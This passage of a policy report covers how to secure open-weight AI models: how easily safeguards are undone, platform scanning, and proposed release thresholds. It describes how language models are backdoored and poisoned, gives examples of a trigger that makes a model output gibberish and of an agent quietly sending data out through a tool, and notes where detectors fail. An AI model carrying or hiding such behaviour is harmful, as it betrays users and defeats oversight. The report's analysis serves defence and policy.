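Maiwald and colleagues call the robust protection of open-weight models an unsolved problem. Experiments so far have used models far smaller than those that cause most concern. Kimi K3, for example, has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. The evidence is mixed on whether safeguards become harder to undo as models grow. Maiwald and colleagues needed about five times as much computing power to undo the filter in their largest model as in the next largest. In the experiments by Glarou and Jaggi, the amount of text needed to undo document filtering fell from 130,000 to 100,000 tokens as the models grew. The amount needed to undo token filtering rose from 160,000 to 230,000 tokens, and with suppression it grew more than fivefold.

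Making a safeguard much more expensive to remove might not help much, because only one person or group has to pay. If undoing a filter cost $100,000 instead of $50, most criminals could not afford it, but a single wealthy group could do it and publish the resulting model. Researchers usually report the cost of one attack, which is the right figure for an attacker who works alone. When people can copy a model freely, it also matters whether an attacker who pays that cost is likely to share the modified version.

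Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the most dangerous data as well as to models. Their results give this idea some support. A model trained without data on a particular family of viruses did not learn to predict that family's proteins well from data on other families, so someone who wanted that ability would need the missing data. Restrictions could work for experimental results that laboratories have not yet published, but they would come too late for most of the proteins in the study, which are already in public databases.

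It is also hard to tell how well real products are protected. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading developers said they filtered harmful material from their training data, but none said precisely what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the result. And filtering one model's training data does little good once another developer publishes an equally capable model without filtering.

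## What protection can hosting platforms and users add?

The websites that distribute open models, the companies that run them for customers and the users can all add protection that doesn't depend on the developer. How much they achieve depends on the type of danger. A downloaded model may come with malicious code that attacks the computer it runs on. Someone may have trained the model to work normally until a particular cue triggers hidden behaviour. A model with neither fault can still help its user commit a crime.

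Most users welcome protection against malicious code and hidden behaviour, because they would be the victims. A person who wants to misuse a model looks for a way around it. The table lists the main protections in order, from upload to use:

| Protection | Malicious code | Hidden behaviour | Misuse of a sound model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload: scanning files | Finds much of it | Not yet reliable | No effect |
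| Upload: formats that hold only data | Prevent most of it | No effect | No effect |
| Upload: signatures | Expose impostors | Expose impostors | No effect |
| Download: gated access | Little effect | Little effect | Discourages casual users until someone shares a copy |
| Download: takedown | Removes the main copy | Removes the main copy | Slows casual users |
| Use: customer checks and filters | Little effect | May catch some bad outputs | Works on that host's customers |
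| Use: limits on what an agent can reach | Limit the damage | Limit the damage | No effect if the criminal sets the limits |

### Scanning and signing at upload

Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, most of them made by people outside the company. Many are stored in a file format called pickle. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object in a computer's memory, and the instructions can include running a program. A criminal can therefore publish what looks like a useful model and take over the machine of anyone who loads it.

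The best remedy is a file format that cannot hold executable instructions. Hugging Face developed one called safetensors, which contains "pure data", according to the company's *Model safety*. It has been slowly moving software over to the format. Safetensors does not protect against hidden behaviour, because that is stored in the model's weights.

Hugging Face relies on scanning for everything else. Its *Malware Scanning* explains that a scanner checks every file each time someone changes a repository, the online folder that holds a model. The scanner, an open-source antivirus program called ClamAV, doesn't detect attacks that use pickle. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes a second check that reads a pickle file without running it, lists the outside functions it would call and highlights suspicious ones. The site also displays findings from the security firms Protect AI and JFrog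 and, since October 2025, from the malware-analysis service VirusTotal (2025). VirusTotal continuously scans more than 2.2 million public repositories of models and datasets, according to Plushcap's *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security*.

Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that by April 1, 2025, the company had scanned 4.47 million model versions and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models. Most of these were not necessarily attacks. Protect AI treats any code that runs automatically as unsafe, whatever its purpose, because attackers can disguise harmful code as harmless. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* notes that code inside a model file is not always malicious. JFrog says its scanner, which tries to determine what the code does, eliminates 96% of the false alarms on Hugging Face, but JFrog sells the scanner.

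Scanners also miss threats. In 2024 Protect AI checked more than 400,000 models and found 3,354 that could run arbitrary code. Hugging Face's scans at the time had not marked 1,347 of these (40%) as unsafe. Hugging Face has since added more scanners, but attackers can hide code by compressing or encoding it, and the company warns that its scan of pickle files is not "100% foolproof".

When a scanner finds something, visitors to the page see a warning, and Hugging Face advises the owner to remove the file. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes the warning as a little tag next to the file. Programmers often download models with a script and never look at the page, so a company that relies on these scans should have its own software refuse any file with a warning. Hugging Face can also go further, since its content policy, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Hugging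 Face Content Policy*, makes malicious code "subject to immediate action". It has its own reason to act, because the July break-in at Hugging Face began with a malicious dataset.

Publishers can also sign their uploads with a cryptographic key. A valid signature shows that a file came from the holder of the key and that nobody has altered it since. For example, this helps a hospital avoid a doctored copy of Kimi K3 from someone posing as Moonshot. As Hugging Face points out, a signature guarantees the file's origin but not its safety. The signature will still be valid if the publisher itself put something harmful in the model.

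### How few documents it takes to plant a hidden behaviour

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only in response to a trigger, such as a certain phrase. Ordinary tests usually miss it because they don't contain the trigger. The backdoor might come from the developer, from someone who fine-tunes a published model and uploads the altered version, or from someone who plants documents on public websites that a developer then collects as training data.

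*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker must control a fixed percentage of a model's training text. Researchers had assumed so, which made planting documents look impractical for large models. The team, mainly from AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training text, designed to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

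Adding 250 poisoned documents worked at every model size, though 100 were not enough. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the data. The same was true of fine-tuning data, which the team poisoned to teach a Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger accompanied them.

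Gibberish is easy to notice and does little damage. Kimi K3 also has more than 200 times as many parameters as the largest model in the experiment. In a related test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The experiments make it plausible that an outsider could poison a large model, but they don't show that anyone has done it to a popular one.

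Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks*, cites Protect AI's figure of 352,000 to argue that the danger is already "a well-established feature" of open models. The figure does not support this claim, because Protect AI's scanner checks model files for dangerous code and suspicious structures, not for hidden behaviour that training has given the weights. Fedasiuk also describes the figure as a count of files, but Protect AI counted issues.

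### How well detection works

In 2020, IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started a programme on detecting backdoors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights, ideally by comparing them with those of clean models. It is fast but loses much of its power on large models. Trigger inversion works backwards from the bad behaviour to find an input that causes it. This was arguably the most successful method in the programme's contests, but it requires far more computing.

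Neither method has solved the problem for large language models. These models accept a practically unlimited number of inputs, and the trigger may be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation instead of a phrase. Reese and colleagues say this makes traditional methods of detection "obsolete and computationally infeasible". They also found that models can pick up similar weaknesses by accident, so finding one doesn't prove sabotage. Removing a backdoor without damaging the model is also an unsolved problem, and the owner can't be certain that no part of the backdoor remains.

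Less than two weeks later, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced more encouraging research on open-weight models. Microsoft's scanner relies on language models' tendency to memorise the examples that poisoned them. It has the model generate text, looks for recurring phrases, and ranks them by how strangely the model responds to each. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner caught 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed output, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters.

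A test on 13 clean models is too small to establish that a scanner has a low rate of false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would have about a one-in-four chance of flagging none of the 13. On a site with two million models, even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 20,000 false alarms, and someone would have to investigate each of them.

Vaguer triggers are also harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test of the first step in Microsoft's method on a model whose trigger was an obsessive tone about a fictional series rather than a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it.

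In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), another scanner correctly identified all three backdoored models in a set of eight but labeled the five clean ones "suspicious". It separated the two groups but could not confirm that any model was clean, an assurance a bank or hospital would want before installing one.

A backdoor may be easier to detect when it activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites experiments in which a simple classifier detected almost perfectly, from a model's internal activity, when the model was about to misbehave, even without information about the trigger. However, the researchers had built the backdoors themselves, and a skilled attacker might train a model to avoid producing such signals. Still, anyone who runs an open-weight model can monitor it this way, whereas customers of a closed model must rely on the provider to do so.

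### Gating and takedown

A developer can require people to request access before they download a model. Hugging Face's *Gated models* says that applicants share their username and email address. *Gated datasets* describes the same system for datasets in more detail. The publisher can also ask for details such as company and country, and can approve each request by hand, but approval is automatic by default. Gating therefore mainly records who agreed to the licence, unless the publisher checks the answers.

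The publisher can also revoke a user's access, but this only stops further downloads. Existing copies may be on a cloud company's machines. Exoscale's *Deploy gated model* explains that customers of this cloud provider must prove they have access to a gated model when they import it. The service then runs its own stored copy, so revoking a customer's access on Hugging Face would probably not stop the model from running.

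If a gated or public model turns out to be harmful, the hosting site can act against it. Anyone can report a repository, and according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, the report opens a public discussion. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* says that when users flag a model as high risk, the company can show it less prominently, ask the owner to gate it or make it private, or disable access. Showing a model less prominently can help when the main worry is casual misuse, since most casual users choose from what the site shows them.

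Removal works poorly against an organised group. Civitai, a site for image models, announced a ban on models that imitate real people after 404 Media showed that people were using the site to make nonconsensual pornography. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users downloaded the models during the notice period and uploaded them to Hugging Face. A shorter notice period would have given them less time, but it would also have been harder on people who had uploaded harmless models.

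### Hosts and agents

Companies that run open models for customers can screen requests, unlike sites that only distribute the files. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell access to open models and offer filters that customers can apply to them. But a customer who rents servers and loads the weights onto them can leave the filters out. The cloud company then has to judge misuse from the customer's identity, payments and pattern of use, much as it would with any other program.

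Fedasiuk proposes that the US Commerce Department set minimum standards for models served through American clouds, for example in how well they resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards). In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used common jailbreaks, while comparable American models complied with 8%.

Much would depend on what the government tested. If it tested the weights alone, clouds would have to drop many open models, including ones that businesses use safely. If it tested the whole service, a cloud could keep a permissive model by adding good filters. Testing the service makes more sense because the filters are the part that a customer can't remove by fine-tuning. Security teams would still need a way to get exceptions, or a compliant host would block the same defensive work that closed models blocked for Hugging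 Face.

Agents need different protection. An agent is a model connected to software that lets it act, for instance by running programs or sending messages. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall), Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face argues that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around the model, including the permissions an agent receives and the use of sandboxes, which isolate a program from the rest of the computer.

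*SilentCall* (2026) illustrates why permissions matter. The researchers gave an open-weight agent a backdoor. When the trigger was present, the agent answered the user as usual but also sent data to an outsider through one of its tools, so reading the replies would not have revealed the attack. A filter that checks each tool call might catch this, and it needs no access to the weights or training data. But *SilentCall* also cites an experiment in which two widely used guardrail programs failed to stop a similar attack.

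A fixed limit on what an agent can access is harder to get around than a filter that has to recognise bad intent. An agent that sorts invoices, for example, only needs to read a folder and write to a ledger. If its sandbox blocks connections outside the company, it can't send the invoices to a thief, even if malicious code, a backdoor or instructions hidden in an invoice make it try. Such limits make agents somewhat less convenient to use, and they are less practical for an agent whose job is to search the web.

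### Tracing a renamed model

A user can't choose sensible precautions without knowing which model a product contains. The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party warn that a model can be "adapted, renamed, and passed into other products". In an investigation that included document requests to Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the Cursor coding tool, they found that much of the American economy's use of Chinese models is hard to track.

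Suppose a startup fine-tunes a Qwen model on legal documents and renames it. A second company builds that model into a contract-checking service, and a law firm subscribes. The law firm sees only the name of the service, and the second company may never have asked where the startup got its model. If researchers then discover a backdoor in the original Qwen model, which ordinary fine-tuning might not have removed, neither the law firm nor the second company knows it may be affected.

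A list of each AI product's components would help customers check whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. Software companies already produce such lists, called software bills of materials. For an AI product, the list would name the original model and its exact version, everyone who modified it, the datasets they used, the supporting software and the company that runs the product. A cryptographic fingerprint of each file would let a customer confirm that the file matches the list.

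Such lists rely on suppliers to tell the truth, and many suppliers don't know a model's whole history. Someone who has the weights of both the original model and the suspected derivative can often recognise the connection, because fine-tuning tends to change most weights only slightly. The law firm in the example has neither set, so an auditor with access to the supplier's files would have to make the comparison.

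Whether using a Chinese model sends data to China depends on who hosts it. If a service runs the weights on American machines, the Chinese developer normally receives no user data, but a product that calls DeepSeek's own API sends every request to DeepSeek. Fedasiuk therefore wants the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, to make AI providers disclose where they process and store data. Many businesses would find this more useful than the model's name alone.

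### The September 2026 advisory

A component list would also miss distillation, because a model trained on another model's answers contains none of that model's weights. On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American frontier models on an industrial scale. WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a notice to American water utilities, identifies the companies as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai.

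The agencies allege that the campaigns began by late 2024 and form the core of how these companies develop models. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports their allegation that Moonshot used 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and K3. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies believed the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns, a weaker claim than that it directed them. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

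The advisory is about how Chinese companies obtained their models' abilities. It does not report malicious code or backdoors in the models. WaterISAC told utilities that the recommended measures were meant for AI developers.

The methods it describes matter for any scheme that relies on checking customers. The companies allegedly used fraudulent accounts and sent requests through clouds and resellers that removed identifying data. They allegedly also used a grey market of intermediaries known as transfer stations, and switched to another route automatically when a provider blocked one. A host may therefore have checked its direct customer properly and still not know who is sending the requests. Criminals can use the same intermediaries, so identity checks work only if resellers do them too.

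The agencies recommend better detection and that companies share more information with each other. They also suggest that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objects that a customer suspected by mistake would get worse answers and have no way of finding out. The practice would also give hosted models a hidden behaviour of their own, which would make it harder to argue that they are more trustworthy than downloaded ones.

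### Copies elsewhere and the power of a few hosts

Someone who runs a model privately can avoid all of these protections. Fedasiuk counts dozens of mirrors and third-party sites that offer DeepSeek and Qwen models, and people can also pass files directly to each other. Platform rules therefore help people who want a safe copy more than they hinder determined criminals. Very large models are a partial exception because most people use them through a host.

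Each new security duty could drive developers to hosts with no screening at all. Fedasiuk acknowledges this risk, although he would like the Commerce Department to impose binding requirements on sites like Hugging Face. ClamAV and several pickle scanners are free, so even a small site could scan its files and display the results. But only the largest companies could afford to trace the history of every upload or test each model for backdoors. A law could require every site to scan its files and reserve heavier duties for sites with many users or for the most capable models.

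Liability for harmful models that get through is also unsettled. Fedasiuk says no American framework assigns it to the people who poison models or to the sites that distribute them. In July 2025, Pillar Security reported a way of hiding malicious instructions that affected about 1.5 million model files, and Hugging Face declined to classify it as a security issue. The episode shows that a private company decides what its scans cover. Fedasiuk also takes it to mean that Hugging Face regards checking its models as somebody else's problem, which is unfair to a site that scans every file.

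Giving hosts more duties also gives them more power over what people can use. Civitai banned its models of real people under pressure from payment processors, whose decisions users could not appeal. Few people will regret losing those models, but the same pressure could lead hosts to remove a model for political or commercial reasons. In Hall's article, the Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica questions leaving the most powerful AI in the hands of a few companies. A similar worry applies if a few hosts decide which open models remain easy to find.

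Warnings raise this problem much less than removals do, because a user who disagrees with a warning can ignore it. A site can therefore warn on weak evidence, such as unexplained code or an uncertain backdoor scan, and reserve removal for clear cases. When it removes a model, it can publish the reason and let the owner appeal to someone who did not make the decision.

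## Should permission to release depend on what a model can do?

Hosts can do little about a dangerous model once people have their own copies, so the best chance to prevent misuse is before publication. One proposal would let developers freely publish any model below a danger threshold but would set conditions on releasing models above it. A university could publish a small language model without asking permission, while a model that could break into a power company's network might stay on its developer's servers or go only to vetted users.

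A capability threshold appeals to people on both sides of the dispute because it doesn't treat openness itself as the danger. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), a law firm's commentary, describes such a threshold as easier to justify in law than any rule based on openness.

### What a threshold has to settle

Most proposals name the same dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that escape human control. It is harder to decide how much ability is too much. Özcan and colleagues compare two expert reports on AI and biology. The National Academies of Sciences studied specialised design tools and found that these tools could not produce a pandemic pathogen on their own. The RAND Corporation studied general language models and warned that these models were fast approaching expert performance. Both agreed that making a biological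 weapon still took considerable expertise, but the National Academies suggested monitoring and RAND suggested preventive limits. A usable threshold must therefore specify a task, a kind of user and an amount of help, such as enabling someone with basic laboratory training to make a known virus.

Someone also has to run the tests. A developer knows its model best but wants to release it. A government institute can use classified information about real threats. Private evaluators usually depend on fees from the companies they examine. Good evaluators are scarce. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) says the evaluations and outside audits in an OpenAI blueprint for federal rules depend on prerequisites that the blueprint doesn't state.

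The case for a stricter threshold for open models is that mistakes last longer. As an invented example, suppose testers miss a dangerous ability, and criminals do the same damage every month they can use it. The provider of a hosted model might notice and remove the ability after two months, while misuse of an open model might continue for two years until defences catch up. The mistake would then do 12 times as much damage with the open model. If both forms of release brought equal benefits, a regulator who accepted a 6% chance of this mistake for the hosted model should accept only 0.5% for the open one. In practice, the benefits are rarely equal, and the difference in damage shrinks if criminals can already download an equally capable model.

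### Monitoring, tiers and the European exemption

In 2024 the US government considered whether to restrict open weights at all. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a chapter of the agency's report that year, describes three approaches: restricting publication, monitoring models while preparing to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. The agency recommended the second, which would give officials time to hire experts and collect evidence. They could still propose restrictions if the risks became unacceptable.

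NTIA doubted that restrictions would work if other countries didn't adopt them. It also warned that a badly chosen threshold could miss real harms. People were already making sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults with models well below 10 billion parameters, the minimum size in the government's definition of a "dual-use foundation model". But monitoring has a serious weakness for open models, because officials may not see evidence of harm until after a model is published, when they can apply the lesson only to the next one.

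Özcan and colleagues prefer to decide before release whether a model can be published openly. Government institutes such as AISI would define the thresholds and test methods, and a developer would have to show that publishing its model was safe enough. Most models would remain open. Credentialed researchers could download a scientifically useful model that exceeded the threshold, much as the UK Biobank shares medical data with approved scientists. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox without access to its weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any form of open release.

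The sandbox is the safer option, because researchers can leak a model they download, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA model. Özcan and colleagues also expect developers to pay for these arrangements, which small open-source teams may not be able to afford.

The European Union has put a threshold into law. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them for regulators and companies that build on them, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers are exempt from the documentation duties, but not the other two, if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and information about its design and use.

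The exemption lapses if the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, although the developer can contest it. The European Commission can also designate a model because of its capabilities. The developer of such a model, whether open or closed, must test it, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect it against theft. Özcan and colleagues report that, because open models are hard to monitor after release, the EU's voluntary code of practice puts more weight on safeguards and documentation beforehand.

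The Act does not require a developer to get permission before publishing a model. The Commission can later order the developer to withdraw or recall it, but for open weights such an order would only stop the developer and other companies within the EU's reach from distributing more copies.

### Voluntary review in the United States

The United States chose a voluntary system. The White House's June 2 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorise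 compulsory licences for developing or publishing models.

The order doesn't mention open weights, but in August Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that the resulting framework exempted open-weight models, though officials were considering including them. The exemption makes little sense for security, since early testing matters most when nobody can correct a mistake later. CEPA, a think tank, points out that it also puts American companies with closed models at a commercial disadvantage, because they carry an extra burden while competing against cheaper open models.

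Officials also kept the framework secret. On September 9 a coalition asked the president to release it, in a letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026). Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. This seems right, because a developer that knew the test questions could train its model to avoid the threshold, but it can't abuse knowledge of who makes the decision or how to appeal.

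The Center for American Progress, another think tank, calls the programme voluntary in name only, because the administration had shown with its export controls on Anthropic what could happen to a company that displeased it. That threat gives companies some reason to comply, but they can't tell in advance what would satisfy officials.

On September 29 the heads of six companies, including Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, an internal team checks those controls, an outside auditor assesses them, and a board committee oversees the work. The accord created no legal duties, although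 Trump called it morally binding.

The accord sets no capability threshold for release and has no separate provision for open weights, although Meta and Nvidia both publish them. Its controls suit hosted models better than open ones, because a developer can't monitor a model running on other people's computers. An auditor could still ask whether the company had tested an open model thoroughly before publishing it.

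### An industry regulator and two bills

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed that the industry set up its own testing body. According to Just Security, it would be patterned on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, an industry body that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. Such a body could hire specialists faster than a government agency and update its tests without waiting for Congress. But its members would have an interest in rules that suited them, and a developer that publishes weights abroad might see no reason to join. Just Security describes no separate rule for open weights in Hassabis's plan, but its own article recommends the same tests for open and closed models.

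In Congress, the main proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a developer's duties depend on its size. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers, in which each higher tier also carries the duties of those below it:

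| Developer | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model, report serious incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish a safety framework, have an auditor check compliance every year |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Have a licensed outside organisation judge whether the safety measures are good enough |

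The licensed organisation asks whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If it finds an imminent risk of catastrophe, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. A catastrophe is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The Secretary can then suspend the model. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final order lasts 90 days, after which the Secretary needs a new finding to renew it.

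The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers open weights but doesn't set a stricter standard for them. Making a model available for copying or modification counts as deploying it. Releasing the weights of a model that people could previously use only through an API can count as a "substantial modification", which requires a new public report. But no developer needs approval before publishing a model.

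The draft Anthropic circulated, which Politico published in October, would make it harder to block a model. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that there was a foreseeable and imminent risk on a similar scale. Evaluators would register with the department but would not need a licence. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the court would have to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer and users. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

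Neither Stanciuc nor Hashim describes a separate rule for open weights in the draft. Requiring the government to go to court protects developers from arbitrary decisions like the June export order. But uploading an open model's weights takes only hours, so a court's decision is useful only if the developer has to wait for it before release.

Hashim also criticises the draft for not letting the department set standards for evaluators. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by contrast, says governments and industry should set such standards. The company has promised to rewrite the draft's wording on overriding state laws and suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other criticisms.

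Both bills would override state laws on reporting and outside audits of frontier models. Those laws are not very strict either. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice passed.

| Scheme | What brings a model under it | Strongest response | Treatment of open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTIA, 2024 | Evidence from monitoring | Restrictions proposed later | No immediate limits |
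| *Beyond the Binary* | Dangerous ability | No open release | Free below the threshold, restricted above it |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations or designation | Order to withdraw the model | Exemption lapses at systemic risk |
| June 2 order | Classified cyber threshold | None in the order | Exempt as of August 2026 |
| White House accord | Frontier model from a signatory | Company fixes the problem | No separate provision |
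| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 operations | Temporary suspension | Publication counts as deployment |
| Anthropic's draft | Imminent catastrophic risk, for blocking | Court order | No separate rule reported |

### One model under two schemes

Suppose an American startup has trained an open model that builds exploits about as well as GLM-5.3 but gives a novice little help with biology. The startup used 2 × 10^26 operations, and over three years it has earned $300 million and spent $3 billion on AI.

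Under the scheme in *Beyond the Binary*, a government institute would test the model against specific threats before release. If its hacking ability exceeded the cyber threshold, its low biology score would not offset that, because a criminal needs only one dangerous ability. The startup could offer the model in a sandbox and let vetted security teams download it. The download would matter to a team like Hugging Face's, which wanted to keep an attacker's data on its own machines.

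Because GLM-5.3 is already available, the institute might decide that the startup's model adds little cyber risk and allow the startup to publish it. If the model had also been able to help a novice make a virus, GLM-5.3's availability would not have justified publishing it.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the startup would be a "large" developer. It would have to publish a safety framework and a report on the model, and an auditor would check each year whether it had followed the framework. No outside organisation would have to judge whether the framework was strict enough. If the framework allowed it, the startup could publish the weights.

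The Commerce Secretary could intervene after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, but the startup would have two good arguments. First, no attack was imminent, since criminals might need months to put the model to use. Second, the bill concerns help with cyber weapons that is "not publicly available", and anyone can download GLM-5.3. The Secretary might reply that a separate exception for public information does not cover information available only from other AI models. That limit would keep one dangerous release from automatically excusing the next, but the bill is unclear about which provision would prevail.

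A suspension issued before the upload would keep the weights private for a time. A suspension issued afterwards could stop the startup from distributing the model but would not remove copies that others had already downloaded. If the startup had trained an equally capable model with half the computing power, the Act would not have applied, because it covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

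### Tests miss what later tools make possible

A test can become outdated within a year, as OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss did. Testers can allow for better tools by setting the threshold below the dangerous level of ability, but nobody knows how far below it should be. A threshold that is too low will keep many harmless models from being released.

Developers could also offer a model through an API before publishing its weights. In a comment to NTIA, Anthony Barrett recommended withholding the weights until people had used the hosted model for long enough without substantial harm. Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 for 11 days before publishing the weights, which is long enough to catch obvious faults but not to see what people might build around the model. Developers also learn little from a hosted trial about determined attackers, who can avoid being watched by waiting for the weights.

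### Computing power is a poor measure of danger

The compute thresholds in these schemes, like the limit in the Diffusion Rule, become less useful as training methods improve. Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the FRONTIER Act, criticises it for letting officials raise the threshold but not lower it.

The FRONTIER Act's threshold may already be too high for open models. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter for each token. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, so its training would pass the EU's threshold after about 16 trillion tokens and the American one after about 160 trillion. Moonshot trained the original Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion. K3 is probably above the European threshold and, even counting later stages of training, may well be below the American one. The FRONTIER Act could therefore fail to cover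 a model that completed a 32-step simulated attack.

King suggests a model should also qualify if it scores high enough on benchmarks the Commerce Department chooses. This would tie the law more closely to danger. But developers would then have a reason to make their models score low, so the department would need some secret questions and the right to retrain a model before testing it. Computing power could still help decide which models to test first.

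### Do thresholds protect large companies?

Mishcon de Reya thinks AI companies should not set the thresholds alone. It also points out that a rich laboratory can absorb the cost of compulsory testing more easily than a small open-source team. To address this, Anthropic proposes exempting smaller developers. The FRONTIER Act similarly reserves the most expensive duties for companies with both high revenue and high spending.

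A small company can still make a dangerous model. King notes that a research company could spend well over $10 billion and avoid the top tier because it had no revenue, and wants either revenue or spending to be enough to place a company in that tier. But that would not cover a developer that needed little money to build a dangerous model. Free government testing would protect small developers better, because the law could then cover every dangerous model without giving large companies an advantage. King wants Congress to invest heavily in CAISI, and an earlier draft of the bill would have given it $100 million a year.

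Paid evaluators create another problem because they compete for customers. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects evaluators under Anthropic's draft to offer the least demanding audits at the lowest price. King thinks the FRONTIER Act would prevent this by letting the government revoke a bad evaluator's licence. The threat should make evaluators more careful, but if a poor evaluation leads a company to publish a dangerous model's weights, revoking the licence won't undo the release.

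### Foreign developers and altered copies

A national threshold can't stop a foreign company from publishing a model. Özcan and colleagues give an example from 2025, when Anthropic warned that its closed Claude Opus 4 might pose a high risk of helping with chemical or biological weapons. DeepSeek then published an updated R1 that did better on general benchmarks, though these did not measure the weapons risk.

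This objection is weaker for models that are more capable than any foreign developers have published. Those models would add the most risk if their weights became public, and in 2026 the leading ones were American. A threshold would achieve little by blocking an American model that only matched Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it could prevent the publication of a much stronger one. Governments can also test foreign open models to warn defenders, as AISI and CAISI did with Kimi K3. Just Security favors having a neutral international agency do the testing. Whether a government should require models to pass before they can enter its market is a separate question.

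Users can also change a model after it passes testing. Testers can try some of these changes first, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, but they can't anticipate every dataset users might train the model on. A developer therefore should not treat a pass as permission to publish every later version.

The FRONTIER Act counts the computing power used for both the original training and later fine-tuning. On one reading, someone who spends $50 altering a covered open model becomes a frontier developer and must publish a safety report. A company might comply, but a criminal would not publish a report after altering the model to stop it refusing harmful requests.

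## What should the United States do about Chinese open models?

American rules on release don't apply to Moonshot or DeepSeek, so officials who worry about Chinese open models have looked for ways to limit their use in the United States. By late November 2026 the Trump administration had accused Chinese developers of theft and tightened chip controls, but it had not restricted the models themselves.

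### What Washington has considered

Officials were complaining about distillation well before Kimi K3 appeared. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that on April 22 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Under the bill, the government would assess attempts to extract abilities from American models and publish a list of those responsible, and it could sanction them. The next day Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, signed a memorandum accusing mainly Chinese organisations of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models.

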